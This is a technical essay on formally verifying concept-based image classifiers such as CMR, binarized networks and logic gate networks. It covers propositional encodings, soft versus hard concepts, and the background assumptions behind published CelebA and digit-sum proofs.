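Debot and colleagues write the condition on the selection variables with an exclusive or, which is correct for two rules. For three or more, a chain such as s₁ ⊕ s₂ ⊕ s₃ is wrong because it is true whenever an odd number of its variables are true. As with class outputs, the formula needs "at least one" together with "at most one".

The faulty chain happens to give the right verdict for properties that mention only concepts and the output, because it adds no new combination of concepts and output. Suppose an assignment selects all three rules. If y is true, at least one rule is true, and selecting only that rule leaves the concepts and output unchanged. If y is false, all three rules are false, and selecting any one of them also leaves both unchanged.

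The faulty chain does cause errors in properties that mention the selected rule. With a third rule added to the example, the property "whenever the selector chooses rule 2 and the answer is yes, concept 2 is absent" should hold. But the faulty chain lets the solver select all three rules at once, so rule 1 can produce the "yes" while concept 2 is present. The chain also slows enumeration. CMR had up to 20 rules per output when adding two digits, and a chain of 20 variables permits 2¹⁹ = 524,288 selections instead of 20.

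Leaving out the "at least one" part, s₁ ∨ s₂ ∨ s₃, is more harmful. The solver may then select no rule, which makes y false for every combination of concepts. Every obligation whose premise can be true therefore gets a spurious countermodel. Prohibitions are unaffected.

### Why the formula covers a model that averages

In the formula, exactly one rule is selected. The running model instead evaluates every rule and averages the results:

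score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_n v_n,

where w_j is the selector's weight for rule j, and v_j is 1 if the concept labels satisfy rule j and 0 otherwise. The model answers "yes" if the score is above 0.5. A proof about T carries over to this model only if T admits every combination of labels and output that the averaging can produce.

For every answer the model gives, T admits an assignment with the same labels and output. Debot and colleagues appeal to a standard interpretation of such mixtures as disjunctions in stochastic logic programming, but this can also be shown directly. If the score is above 0.5, at least one rule must be satisfied, because otherwise every term would be 0. Selecting that rule and keeping the labels gives an assignment that T admits, with the output "yes". If the score is 0.5 or less, at least one rule must be unsatisfied, because otherwise the score would be the sum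 of all weights, which is 1. Selecting the unsatisfied rule gives an admissible assignment with the output "no".

The matching rule need not be the one with the largest weight. Suppose three rules have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the labels satisfy only the last two. The score is 0.6 and the model answers "yes", although the rule with the largest weight is false. T covers this case through either of the satisfied rules. But a property such as "if the selector gives rule 1 the largest weight, the answer is yes only if rule 1 is true" could be proved from T and still be false for the running model. Debot and colleagues consider only properties over concepts and the output, which avoids this problem.

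The argument also works for any other threshold that is at least 0 and below 1. If T entails a prohibition, every rule is false whenever the premise is true, so the score is exactly 0. If T entails an obligation, the score is exactly 1 whenever the premise is true. An engineer can therefore adjust the output threshold within this range without repeating the proof, for instance to reduce false alarms.

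### Hard and soft concepts

So far, each v_j has been 0 or 1 because CMR uses hard concepts, which it gets by thresholding the encoder's probabilities at 0.5. With soft concepts, the rules use these probabilities directly, and v_j is a product with one factor for each relevant concept. The factor is the concept's probability if its role is positive and 1 minus that probability if its role is negative.

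This can break a proved obligation. Suppose the rulebook contains only the rule c₁ ∧ c₂, so that T entails (c₁ ∧ c₂) → y. If the encoder gives each concept a probability of 0.6, both labels are "yes" and the obligation applies, but the score is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the model outputs "no". T does not admit this combination of labels and output, so it no longer over-approximates the model. This can also happen when confidence in each concept is high. With seven conditions at 90% each, the score is 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48, still below the threshold.

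Proved prohibitions still hold when the concepts are probabilities. If T entails A → ¬y and the labels satisfy A, each rule has at least one condition that the labels violate. The probability of that condition is at most 0.5, and multiplying it by the other factors cannot increase it. Every v_j is therefore at most 0.5, and so is their weighted average, so the answer is "no". For example, if the only rule is e ∧ ¬b and a face is certain to have earrings and has a 0.6 probability of being bald, the score is 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, and the model does not output "wavy hair". Unlike with hard concepts, this guarantee depends on the output threshold. If the threshold were lowered to 0.3, the same face would get the output "wavy hair" despite its label "bald".

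Debot and colleagues chose hard concepts for a different reason. They wanted to reduce leakage, which occurs when a concept's probability carries information unrelated to the concept. For example, an encoder could learn to output 0.91 for bald men and 0.94 for bald women, and a task predictor could learn to use the difference. A yes-or-no label can carry much less of this extra information.

### What the rules cost in accuracy

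Debot and colleagues compared CMR with six other concept models and a neural network without concepts (the black box). Four of the concept models are bottlenecks whose task predictors are, respectively, a linear layer, a small neural network, a decision tree and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The Concept Embedding Model (CEM) represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single value. The Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR) generates a new rule for every input, so it has no fixed rulebook to verify.

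The models had to add two handwritten digits, either with concepts for all ten digits or without those for 0 and 1. They also classified coloured digits as even or odd, predicted the three CelebA attributes, recognised the first 10 of the 200 bird species, and classified reviews as positive or negative. The table gives the mean over three runs, in percent.

| Model | Digit sum | Digit sum, no 0 or 1 | Even or odd | CelebA | Birds | Reviews |
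|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, linear | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.1 | 49.0 | 50.6 | 45.2 |
| Bottleneck, neural network | 97.4 | 72.5 | 99.4 | 50.3 | 55.8 | 83.7 |
| Bottleneck, decision tree | 96.7 | 77.6 | 99.4 | 49.6 | 51.8 | 83.2 |
| Bottleneck, XGBoost | 96.7 | 76.5 | 99.4 | 50.4 | 63.0 | 83.8 |
| CEM | 92.4 | 92.9 | 99.3 | 65.4 | 57.0 | 83.3 |
| DCR | 90.7 | 92.2 | 99.0 | 35.7 | 50.0 | 67.3 |
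| Black box | 83.3 | 83.3 | 99.2 | 65.3 | 64.1 | 88.7 |
| CMR | 97.3 | 94.7 | 99.1 | 63.2 | 60.1 | 85.1 |

In most columns, an example counts as correct only if all of its outputs are right, so 63.2% on CelebA means that all three attributes were correct for 63.2% of the photographs. The bird column instead shows the area under the ROC curve, because each species is so rare that a model could get high accuracy by always answering "no". Random guessing gives an area of 50.

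CMR was the best concept model on the digit sums with missing concepts and on the reviews, and second best on the other digit sums, CelebA and birds. It scored 2 to 4 points below the black box on CelebA, birds and reviews. It beat the black box at adding digits, but this is weak evidence that it is better at the task, because the black box had no digit labels to learn from and its results varied widely between runs (the standard error was 8.7 points). All the concept models used hard concepts, so the comparison may underestimate the competitors that normally use soft ones to gain accuracy.

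The 13-point gap between CMR and the bottlenecks on CelebA comes from the selector, which can use the whole photograph. Debot and colleagues prove that CMR can match any neural network on a yes/no task, whatever the concepts are. Their proof uses a rulebook of three rules. One is always true, one requires every concept to be present, and one requires every concept to be absent. For any photograph, the selector can produce a "yes" by choosing the always-true rule, or a "no" by choosing whichever of the other two the labels violate.

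In that extreme case, T permits both outputs for every combination of concepts, and no useful property follows from it. The digit-sum task without concepts for 0 and 1 has a milder form of this problem. If one digit is a 3 and the other is a 0 or a 1, the concepts identify only the 3. The rulebook contains one rule for the sum 3 and another for the sum 4, and the selector has to use the image to choose between them. Accuracy therefore does not indicate how much one can prove about a model, since CMR can gain accuracy by shifting decisions from the rules to the selector.

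### Rules for the concepts themselves

CMR has rules only for the final output. The encoder predicts each concept separately, so T allows a bird to have both the labels "yellow throat" and "black throat". The engineer has to exclude such impossible combinations with background constraints, because they can produce countermodels.

*Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) extends the design to the concepts themselves. In its Hierarchical Concept Memory Reasoner (H-CMR), a neural network predicts a few "source" concepts directly from the photograph. Every other concept has its own selector and its own small rulebook, whose rules refer to other concepts. The selector receives the labels of the concepts in those rules and additional information from the photograph. The model learns an order of the concepts, and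 each concept's rules may mention only earlier concepts. This prevents circular definitions, such as two concepts that depend on each other.

The formula grows accordingly. If concept i has m rules ρ_{i,1} to ρ_{i,m}, it contributes

(exactly one of s_{i,1}, …, s_{i,m}) ∧ (c_i ↔ (s_{i,1} ∧ ρ_{i,1}) ∨ … ∨ (s_{i,m} ∧ ρ_{i,m})).

T is the conjunction of these parts, one for each concept that has rules and one for each class. Source concepts are free variables. Once their labels and all the selections are fixed, the learned order determines every other label.

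The argument about averaging still applies because H-CMR averages over each concept's rules and thresholds the result at 0.5 before using it in later rules. For each concept, at least one rule therefore agrees with the resulting label. Since every concept has its own selection variables, a single admissible assignment can select such a rule for every concept.

This lets engineers prove relations among concepts that they would otherwise have to assume. In an example from Debot and colleagues, whenever the model predicts "black wings", it must predict neither "white wings" nor "pigeon". This property holds if every rule for "white wings" requires black wings to be absent and every rule for "pigeon" requires white wings. Predicting "black wings" then makes all the rules for "white wings" false, which makes all the rules for "pigeon" false.

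All the rules of a concept have to cooperate in such a proof. Two of the rules that H-CMR learned on the bird dataset are

black throat ← ¬yellow throat

black throat ← black upperparts ∧ ¬yellow throat ∧ brown forehead.

Debot and colleagues take the shorter rule as a sign that the model has learned that the two throat colours exclude each other. However, the bird model has five rules per concept, and T entails this exclusion only if every rule for "black throat" is false when the throat is yellow. H-CMR is as flexible as CMR, because two opposite rules for a concept, such as c_i ← c_k and c_i ← ¬c_k, let its selector produce either label for any photograph. With such a pair, T does not constrain how c_i relates to the other concepts.

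The proofs would also be larger. The bird dataset has 112 concepts, at least one of which must be a source. With five rules for each of the others, T has up to 555 selection variables in addition to the 112 concepts. Debot and colleagues suggest using standard verification tools but describe the procedure only in words. In their experiments, they measure accuracy and the effect of human corrections but do not verify any property, so it is unknown how long a proof would take or which relations among concepts a trained H-CMR would satisfy.

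## Other classifiers that can be written as formulas

CMR's formula relates concept labels to the answer and leaves out the network that produces the labels. CMR can be compared with the alternatives by whether the formula's variables are concepts or raw input bits, and whether the formula describes the whole network or only its top.

| Classifier | Variables | What the formula describes |
|---|---|---|
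| Binarized network (every weight and neuron takes one of two values) | input bits | whole network |
| Logic gate network (every neuron is a gate such as "and") | input bits | whole network |
| Bottleneck with yes/no concepts | concepts | task predictor |
| CMR | concepts, selected rule | task predictor, with the choice of rule left open |
| Deep Concept Reasoner, Concept Embedding Model | – | no useful formula |

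Using concepts as inputs lets the engineer write "bald" in a property instead of describing it in pixels. But the proof then doesn't cover the encoder, so she has to trust its labels, whereas a proof over raw bits covers everything between the photograph and the answer.

### Binarized networks

In a binarized neural network, every weight and every neuron's output is either +1 or −1. These networks need little memory and run fast, so engineers use them on phones and embedded devices. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018) translated one into an exact propositional formula in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*. They believed this was the first such translation of a deep network.

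A neuron with weights +1, +1 and −1 and threshold 0 outputs +1 if x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≥ 0, where +1 stands for true and −1 for false. Each of the three terms is +1 or −1, and the third is +1 when x₃ is false. If k of the terms are +1, the sum is k − (3 − k) = 2k − 3, which is at least 0 exactly when k is 2 or 3. The neuron therefore computes "at least two of x₁, x₂, ¬x₃ are true". The negative weight negates x₃, and the threshold determines how many of the three must be true. Logicians call such a condition a cardinality constraint.

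The count depends on how the network codes true and false. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 and 0, so the same weights and threshold give x₁ + x₂ + (1 − x₃) ≥ 1, or "at least one of x₁, x₂, ¬x₃". A proof that uses the wrong coding applies to a different network.

Binarized networks used in practice also contain a few real-valued parameters, because a normalisation step rescales each neuron's sum before the network takes the sign. This step only moves the threshold. Since the sum is a whole number, rounding a fractional threshold up to the next whole number doesn't change the neuron's output. In an example from Narodytska and colleagues, a neuron with weights +1 and −1 has the condition x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1.27 after normalisation. The left side can only be −2, 0 or 2, so the neuron computes x₁ ∨ ¬x₂.

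Large neurons need a more economical translation. SAT solvers usually take a list of clauses, each an "or" of variables and negated variables. Written out directly, "at least 50 of 100" needs one clause for every set of 51 inputs, which is about 10²⁹ clauses. Narodytska and colleagues instead use a sequential counter, which introduces a new variable r_{i,j} that is true when at least j of the first i conditions l₁, …, l_i hold:

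r_{i,j} ↔ r_{i−1,j} ∨ (l_i ∧ r_{i−1,j−1}).

At least j of the first i conditions hold if at least j of the first i − 1 hold, or if at least j − 1 of those hold and condition i also holds. For the three-input neuron, r_{2,1} is x₁ ∨ x₂, r_{2,2} is x₁ ∧ x₂, and the output r_{3,2} is (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₃ ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₂)). For 100 inputs and a count of 50, the counter needs at most 5,000 new variables, with a few clauses each.

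The network in their experiments had 500 neurons in four layers, plus an output layer. Its formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. The network correctly classified 95.7% of ordinary MNIST digits, 71% of rotated digits and 70% of digits on photographic backgrounds. They tested 200 correctly classified images of each kind, giving the solver five minutes per image to decide whether changing every pixel by at most ε grey levels could change the class. At ε = 1, the plain SAT method decided 180 of the ordinary images, 179 of the rotated ones and 191 of those with photographic backgrounds. It proved 138 of the 200 images with photographic backgrounds robust at ε = 1, but only 20 at ε = 3 and 3 at ε = 5.

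All of these properties are local, but the formula describes the network on every input, so it can also be used to check global properties. Narodytska and colleagues proposed one such check, though they did not test it. It joins the formulas of two networks, gives both the same input and requires different outputs. If no assignment satisfies the combined formula, the networks agree on every image. This would be useful for confirming that compressing a network for a phone has not changed its outputs.

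Later work mainly improved the solvers. Jia and Rinard, in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020), treated each "at least k of n" condition as a single unit instead of translating it into clauses. According to Yang and colleagues, this method handles networks with thousands of neurons, but standard proof checkers cannot confirm its answers. Yang and colleagues built a solver whose answers can be checked. It produced independently checked proofs for 99% of the benchmark queries that had no counterexample, compared with 62% for the best earlier method. While building the checker, they found a bug in their own solver. They can also estimate how many inputs violate a property, with a checked result for 86% of queries, up from 4%. The benchmark queries again concern robustness around given inputs.

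A formula for a whole network could in principle let a solver test the rule about bald faces on images, which CMR's formula cannot. If one binarized network predicted both "bald" and "wavy hair", the solver could search for an image that gets both labels. Any countermodel would be a real input to the network, though it might look like noise. This approach is still far from working at the scale of the CelebA version of CMR, which processes photographs with ResNet18, a standard image network with about 11 million real-valued weights.

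### Compiling a network into a decision diagram

The weights need not be ±1 for a neuron to be a Boolean function. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, allow any real weights, as long as the inputs are 0 or 1 and each neuron outputs 1 when its sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. One of their neurons fires when

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52.

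If C is 0, either A or B alone is enough. If C is 1, both are needed, because 1.15 + 0.95 − 1.05 = 1.05 passes the threshold but 1.15 − 1.05 = 0.10 does not. The classifier therefore computes "at least two of A, B, ¬C", the same function as the binarized neuron.

Shi and colleagues turn such functions into decision diagrams. A decision diagram is a flowchart that tests one variable at a time, in a fixed order, and ends in 0 or 1. Paths share the rest of the diagram if the output depends on the remaining variables in the same way. For the neuron above, the diagram tests C and then A. If C and A are both true or both false, the output depends only on B, so these two paths lead to the same test of B. The diagram has four tests in total, compared with eight rows in the truth table.

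Once the diagram exists, finding a satisfying assignment or counting all of them takes time proportional to its size, but building it is harder. For one neuron with n inputs and arbitrary real weights, the diagram can need on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes. With whole-number weights, the bound drops to about n times the sum of the absolute weights and threshold, so rounding the weights can make the diagram much smaller. Shi and colleagues tested rounding on a single neuron that tells the digits 0 and 1 apart from 256 black-and-white pixels. Its accuracy was about 97.8% with one digit of precision in the weights and 98.6% with two. With five digits, the computer ran out of memory in all ten attempts. The proofs apply to the rounded neuron, so that is the version that should be deployed.

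Shi and colleagues also compiled a small convolutional network for the same task, with two convolutional layers and 98.74% accuracy. They used a more compact kind of diagram, which needed only 5,900 nodes to cover 2²⁵⁶ possible images. From it they could compute two of the two-run properties exactly: which pixels the answer is monotone in and which pixels are irrelevant. The answer is monotone in most pixels. The diagram also revealed a provable defect. If three particular pixels are white, the network outputs "0" whatever the other 253 pixels are. They then drew an image that looks like a 1 with those three pixels white, and the network classified it as a 0.

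The diagrams can also be used to compute averages over all possible images. Two networks with the same design were trained to tell 1 from 2, and reached 98.18% and 96.93% accuracy on test images. Over all 2²⁵⁶ images, an adversary needs to flip an average of 11.77 pixels to change the first network's answer and 3.62 to change the second's. On the test images, the averages are 4.47 and 2.61. Nearly all of the 2²⁵⁶ images are noise, so the larger gap mostly concerns images that no one would submit. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applies the same approach to binarized networks by turning their cardinality constraints into decision diagrams.

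### Logic gate networks

A logic gate network is already a circuit, so it needs almost no translation. Each neuron takes two bits and applies one of the 16 possible two-input operations, such as "and", "exclusive or" or "ignore the second input". The wiring is random and stays fixed. Training adjusts a weighted mixture of the 16 operations at every neuron, and the finished network keeps one operation per neuron. Each gate can be encoded in at most four short clauses, without the counter that a binarized neuron needs.

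Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, use this to check global fairness and robustness on tables of personal data. They divide each numerical attribute, such as age, into up to 20 brackets and use a thermometer encoding, in which the third of five brackets becomes 11100. Moving up one bracket then changes one bit. The last layer has a block of output bits for each class. The network predicts the class whose block has the most 1s, and its confidence is that block's share of all the 1s.

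The property compares two runs, so the formula contains two copies of the circuit. It requires that

1. both inputs are valid codes (11100 is valid, 10100 is not),
2. the inputs are similar, which for fairness means that they differ only in the sensitive attributes,
3. the first answer has a confidence above κ, and
4. the two answers differ.

To compare how many 1s two blocks contain, each block goes through a sorting circuit in the formula that moves the 1s to the front. One block then has at least as many 1s as another if it has a 1 wherever the other does. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the property holds. Unlike the method of Athavale and colleagues, this one does not need to approximate softmax, so every counterexample is genuine.

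Kresse and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates each on German Credit, Adult, Law School, COMPAS and a five-class version of Adult. For gender and ethnicity, they searched for the lowest confidence above which each network is fair, with an eight-hour limit. The search finished for every network except the German Credit networks with more than 100 gates per layer, where it finished for only one network for gender. For one of the largest COMPAS networks and one of the smallest German Credit networks, each query took less than 10 seconds. That German Credit network was fair with respect to age at every confidence. For each threshold the search found, they also confirmed that at least one input reaches it, so the fairness results are not vacuous.

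Some of the robustness results are vacuous. On Adult, when each numerical attribute may shift by four or five brackets, the networks are robust only above a confidence level that no input reaches. In the five-class version, at least some of the networks still had inputs above the threshold.

On Adult, the networks reached 82.6% accuracy with 150 output gates and 83.4% with 300. Both are clearly better than always predicting the lower income, so the proofs apply to nontrivial classifiers. The larger output layer slows the solver because more output bits make the confidence finer and the counting harder. Adding gates to the earlier layers slows it only a little. The speed can't be compared directly with that of Athavale and colleagues, because Kresse and colleagues could not reproduce their published times, even after corresponding with them. The published times were mostly under a minute,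 but Kresse and colleagues sometimes measured minutes.

With tabular data, one formula both covers the whole network and uses terms that a lawyer could read, because an input bit means something like "older than 40". Photographs have no such bits, and Kresse and colleagues leave complex image tasks to future work.

### Any predictor with yes/no concepts is a Boolean function

For photographs, concepts are the remaining option. Many earlier concept models allow some formal verification before deployment, although Debot and colleagues motivate CMR by claiming that the task predictors of earlier concept models prevent "any form of formal verification of their decision-making process prior to deployment".

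Suppose a bottleneck has a linear task predictor that receives three concept labels, each 0 or 1, and answers "yes" if

0.9a + 0.7b − 1.2c − 0.5 ≥ 0.

| a | b | c | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.7 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.8 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.1 | no |

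The predictor is the formula y ↔ (a ∨ b) ∧ ¬c. It satisfies the prohibition c → ¬y, as the last four rows show. The same argument applies to nonlinear predictors, because running any deterministic predictor on all 2^k combinations of its k labels yields its complete truth table.

With twelve concepts, running the network on every combination takes 4,096 runs. Debot and colleagues gave their neural-network bottleneck for CelebA three hidden layers of 500 units. That requires roughly half a million multiplications per run and two billion in total, which a laptop can do in about a second. The argument applies to their bottleneck baselines because these use hard concepts. With all 37 CelebA attributes that are not outputs, the table would have 137 billion rows, which would take a lot of computation but is still feasible.

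Some predictors are easy to check even with the 112 bird concepts, which are too many to tabulate. For a linear predictor with a yes/no output, checking a prohibition takes one sum. We fix the concepts in the premise, give every other concept the value that gives the highest score, and check whether the score can reach 0. For c → ¬y, the highest score is 0.9 + 0.7 − 1.2 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the prohibition holds, and the same calculation works for 112 concepts. A decision tree is even easier, because each path from the root to a "yes" is a conjunction of labels, and joining these paths with "or" gives the formula. Debot and colleagues object to trees because they are not differentiable, not because they are opaque. A tree therefore cannot be trained together with the encoder, which is a reason to want CMR but does not affect verification.

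A bottleneck's formula is also tighter than CMR's formula T. It gives exactly one answer for each combination of labels, whereas T can allow both answers because it leaves the selector's choice open. A countermodel from the truth table therefore shows the predictor's actual behavior, and can be spurious only if the encoder never produces those labels. Monotonicity and irrelevance can also be checked exactly, because there is no selector to switch rules between the two runs.

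Their claim is more defensible for soft concepts. If the linear predictor above receives the probabilities a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0.6, the score is 1.6 − 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.38 and the answer is "yes", even though c is also labelled "yes". The prohibition proved with the truth table no longer holds, and no finite table covers all probabilities. Even so, general neural network verifiers routinely handle small networks with twelve real-valued inputs. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks also have real-valued inputs.

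CMR still has two advantages. First, it is easier to read. An expert can read three rules in a minute, but nobody will notice an unexpected rule by reading a truth table with 4,096 rows, even though the table can be used to answer any question about the function it represents. Compiling the table into a decision diagram may shrink it, but the result isn't guaranteed to be short. Second, CMR can be more accurate when the concepts leave out something that matters, because the selector can still use the photograph. When Debot and colleagues removed CelebA concepts step by step, the accuracy of the bottlenecks fell sharply while CMR's stayed high.

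A predictor that can be checked may still fail the check. A neural-network predictor could easily answer "wavy hair" for an odd combination that never occurred in training, such as a bald face with bangs. A CMR rule that requires "not bald" excludes every combination that includes baldness. Debot and colleagues report the check only for CMR, so it is unknown whether the bottlenecks would have failed it.

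### Logic gates on top of concepts

*LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) combines a concept bottleneck with the gates of logic gate networks. The model pairs concepts at random, feeds each pair to a neuron that learns a mixture of the 16 operations, and scores the classes with a linear layer. Learned pairings did no better than random ones. One learned condition for the grasshopper sparrow is "grey primary colour ⊕ olive belly". The table gives accuracy in percent on birds, on 50 kinds of animals (AwA2) and on 100 classes of small photographs (CIFAR-100).

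| Task predictor | Concepts | Birds | Animals | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | soft | 75.2 | 88.8 | 55.4 |
| Linear | hard | 63.6 | 83.0 | 47.4 |
| Neural network | soft | 72.6 | 89.2 | 65.0 |
| LogicCBM | soft | 81.1 | 90.0 | 68.5 |

As published, LogicCBM's gates operate on degrees of truth, so the model is not a propositional formula. For example, a ⊕ b becomes a + b − 2ab, which is 0.5 when both concepts are at 0.5. Thresholding the concepts would make the whole predictor a Boolean function, since each gate neuron would then have only four possible inputs. How much accuracy LogicCBM would lose is unknown, but in the first two rows, hard concepts lowered the linear predictor's accuracy by between 6 and 12 points. A check would need a solver, because the model uses 312 concepts for birds and 925 for CIFAR-100. Vemuri and colleagues did not attempt any verification.

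To test whether the gates recover known logic, the LogicCBM paper uses synthetic images of spheres, cones, cubes and cylinders, with classes defined by formulas such as ¬(c₁ ⊕ c₂) ∧ c₃. LogicCBM found the right formula and made no errors in the three cases the paper lists.

### Models without a useful formula

The Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR) generates a new rule for every input, so an engineer can read the rule for a photograph only after submitting the photograph. Collecting the rules for a million photographs would not be enough to cover every input, because the next photograph may get a different rule.

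A finite formula does exist if the rules are conjunctions of hard concepts, because twelve concepts allow only 531,441 such rules. The formula could list them all without specifying which one applies, as T does for CMR's three. But for any combination of labels, the full list contains a rule that the labels satisfy and another that they violate, so the formula would entail no prohibition or obligation. CMR's proofs work because its rulebook leaves out most of the possible rules. DCR's rules are also fuzzy, with truth values between 0 and 1, which adds the problem of soft concepts.

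The exception is a task whose only inputs are the concepts. Vemuri and colleagues trained DCR on the truth table of a ⊕ b, which has four rows, and four rules cover every possible input.

Concept Embedding Models (CEM) represent each concept by a list of numbers, 30 in the experiments of Debot and colleagues, and use a neural network rather than rules to compute the answer from all the lists. With twelve concepts, the network receives 360 real numbers instead of twelve labels. Two faces with the same labels can have different lists and different answers, so no truth table over the labels exists. Thresholding the concept probabilities does not change this, because each label then only selects one of two lists that the model computes from the photograph.

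A general verifier could still analyse the network that reads the 360 numbers, but the engineer would first have to define which lists of numbers a bald face can produce. This is the same problem as defining "bald" in pixels. The extra numbers also give CEM its high accuracy on CelebA, because they carry information from the photograph that the labels do not contain. CMR uses such information too, but only to choose among a few fixed rules, so a solver can check every choice.

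## Deciding which inputs count as admissible

Background constraints are facts about the concepts, such as "no face is both bald and blond", that an engineer assumes instead of learning from data. Let B be the conjunction of these constraints, and let T be CMR's formula. An assignment is admissible if it satisfies both T and B. A property P holds for every admissible input if no assignment satisfies T ∧ B ∧ ¬P.

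Proving a property P from T and B together is the same as proving the weaker property B → P from T alone, so the proof doesn't cover photographs whose labels violate B. The trained parameters determine T, but B is an assumption about the encoder that somebody has to justify separately.

### The wavy-hair proof

One of the two properties that Debot and colleagues verified is Bald → ¬Wavy_Hair, for the CelebA model with twelve concepts. That model learned three rules for wavy hair:

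1. Wavy_Hair ← 5_o_Clock_Shadow ∧ Arched_Eyebrows ∧ Bags_Under_Eyes ∧ Bald ∧ Bangs ∧ Big_Lips ∧ Big_Nose ∧ Blond_Hair ∧ Blurry ∧ Brown_Hair ∧ Bushy_Eyebrows ∧ Chubby
2. Wavy_Hair ← ¬5_o_Clock_Shadow ∧ ¬Bags_Under_Eyes ∧ ¬Bald ∧ ¬Big_Nose ∧ ¬Bushy_Eyebrows ∧ ¬Chubby
3. Wavy_Hair ← ¬Arched_Eyebrows ∧ ¬Bald ∧ ¬Blond_Hair ∧ ¬Blurry ∧ ¬Chubby

Rules 2 and 3 require "bald" to be absent, so they are false for every face labeled "bald". Rule 1 requires all twelve concepts, including "bald", and is true for exactly one of the 4,096 combinations of labels. If the encoder detects all twelve concepts and the selector chooses rule 1, the model outputs "wavy hair" for a bald face. T therefore has one countermodel to the property and does not entail it.

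Debot and colleagues still count the property as verified because they set rule 1 aside as trivially false, arguing that "bald" and "blond hair" cannot both be active. Their formula does not include this background constraint, ¬(Bald ∧ Blond_Hair). The table shows the effect of adding this constraint or another one.

| Background constraint | Combinations left | Of these, with "bald" | Countermodels |
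|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4,096 | 2,048 | 1 |
| not all twelve concepts at once | 4,095 | 2,047 | 0 |
| not both bald and blond | 3,072 | 1,024 | 0 |
| not both bald and with bangs | 3,072 | 1,024 | 0 |
| at most one of bald, blond and brown | 2,048 | 512 | 0 |

Any of these constraints completes the proof. The best choice is the weakest one the engineer can justify, because the proof does not cover the combinations B excludes. Here it is enough to assume that the encoder never detects all twelve concepts at once, which is much more plausible than assuming that it never confuses a shiny scalp with blond hair.

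Even the weakest assumption is not guaranteed to hold. The CelebA encoder has a separate sigmoid output, between 0 and 1, for each concept, and the design does not prevent all twelve outputs from exceeding 0.5 at once. An ordinary photograph is very unlikely to cause this, but a corrupted image might. The model would then output "wavy hair" if the selector gave rule 1 a weight above 0.5. Such weights may well be common, because the selector must give rule 1 at least half of the weight to produce a "no" for a face that satisfies both other rules but does not have wavy hair.

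### What the constraint has to be true of

"Bald excludes blond" could be a claim about faces, about the labels in a dataset, or about the encoder's outputs. The proof requires it to hold for the encoder's outputs on every input the model may receive. The claims about faces and labels are easier to believe, but both are doubtful, and neither would imply the claim about outputs even if it were true.

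*Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2023) treats "bald" together with any hair colour as inconsistent in CelebA. But the paper's own dataset, FH37K, distinguishes people who are bald only on top from those who are bald on top and at the sides. A man with a bald crown and blond hair above his ears could correctly be labelled both bald and blond in CelebA, depending on what "bald" means there. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2023) report in *LogicNet* that CelebA has no definitive guide to the meaning of its 40 attributes. They sorted the relationships between attributes by their own judgement, and even their "strong" category only means that a violation is impossible in most cases.

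CelebA's labels also break constraints that look safe. The LogicNet paper counts 1,503 images labeled both "bald" and "receding hairline", which it treats as incompatible, and 235 labeled both "mustache" and "no beard". An encoder that reproduced the original labels perfectly would therefore violate these constraints too. After cleaning the labels of the validation and test images, Wu and colleagues had changed at least one label on 63,557 images, or 31.8%.

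### One digit per image

In the second experiment of Debot and colleagues, the task is to add two handwritten digits. The model has ten concepts per image, one for each digit, and 19 outputs for the sums from 0 to 18. The property requires that whenever the model outputs a sum, it has detected at most one digit in each image. For two different digits i and j in the same image, this means y → ¬(c_i ∧ c_j).

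The rules alone are enough to prove this, without a background constraint. CMR learned one rule for each pair of digits with the right sum, and each rule requires the other 18 concepts to be absent. For example, one rule for the sum 3 requires a 2 in the first image, a 1 in the second, and no other digit in either. Each rule is true for exactly one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of concept labels, and that combination has one digit per image.

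However, the property could not have failed in the running model, whatever rules the model had learned. The encoder applies a softmax to each image's ten digit scores, so the ten probabilities add up to 1 and at most one can exceed 0.5. (The threshold has to be strict because rounding could give two digits a probability of exactly 0.5 each, and both would otherwise count as "yes".) Each image therefore has eleven possible outcomes, one of the ten digits or none, and the two images together have 11² = 121.

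If the engineer adds this fact about the softmax to B, the check no longer tests the rules. All 121 combinations have at most one digit per image, so the property would hold even if every rule were always true. If the engineer leaves the fact out, the check does test the rules, but passing it doesn't make the running model any safer.

The softmax guarantees that at most one digit per image scores above 0.5, and sometimes none does. In 21 of the 121 combinations, at least one image has no digit above 0.5, so all rules are false and the model outputs no sum. A requirement that the model always output some sum would therefore fail, but an engineer who had written "exactly one digit per image" into B would miss these cases.

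The model for coloured digits has a softmax over the ten digits but separate sigmoids for "red" and "green", so it can label a digit with both colours or neither. Its twelve concepts allow 11 × 4 = 44 combinations instead of 4,096. The engineer can assume that the digits are mutually exclusive, but not that the colours are.

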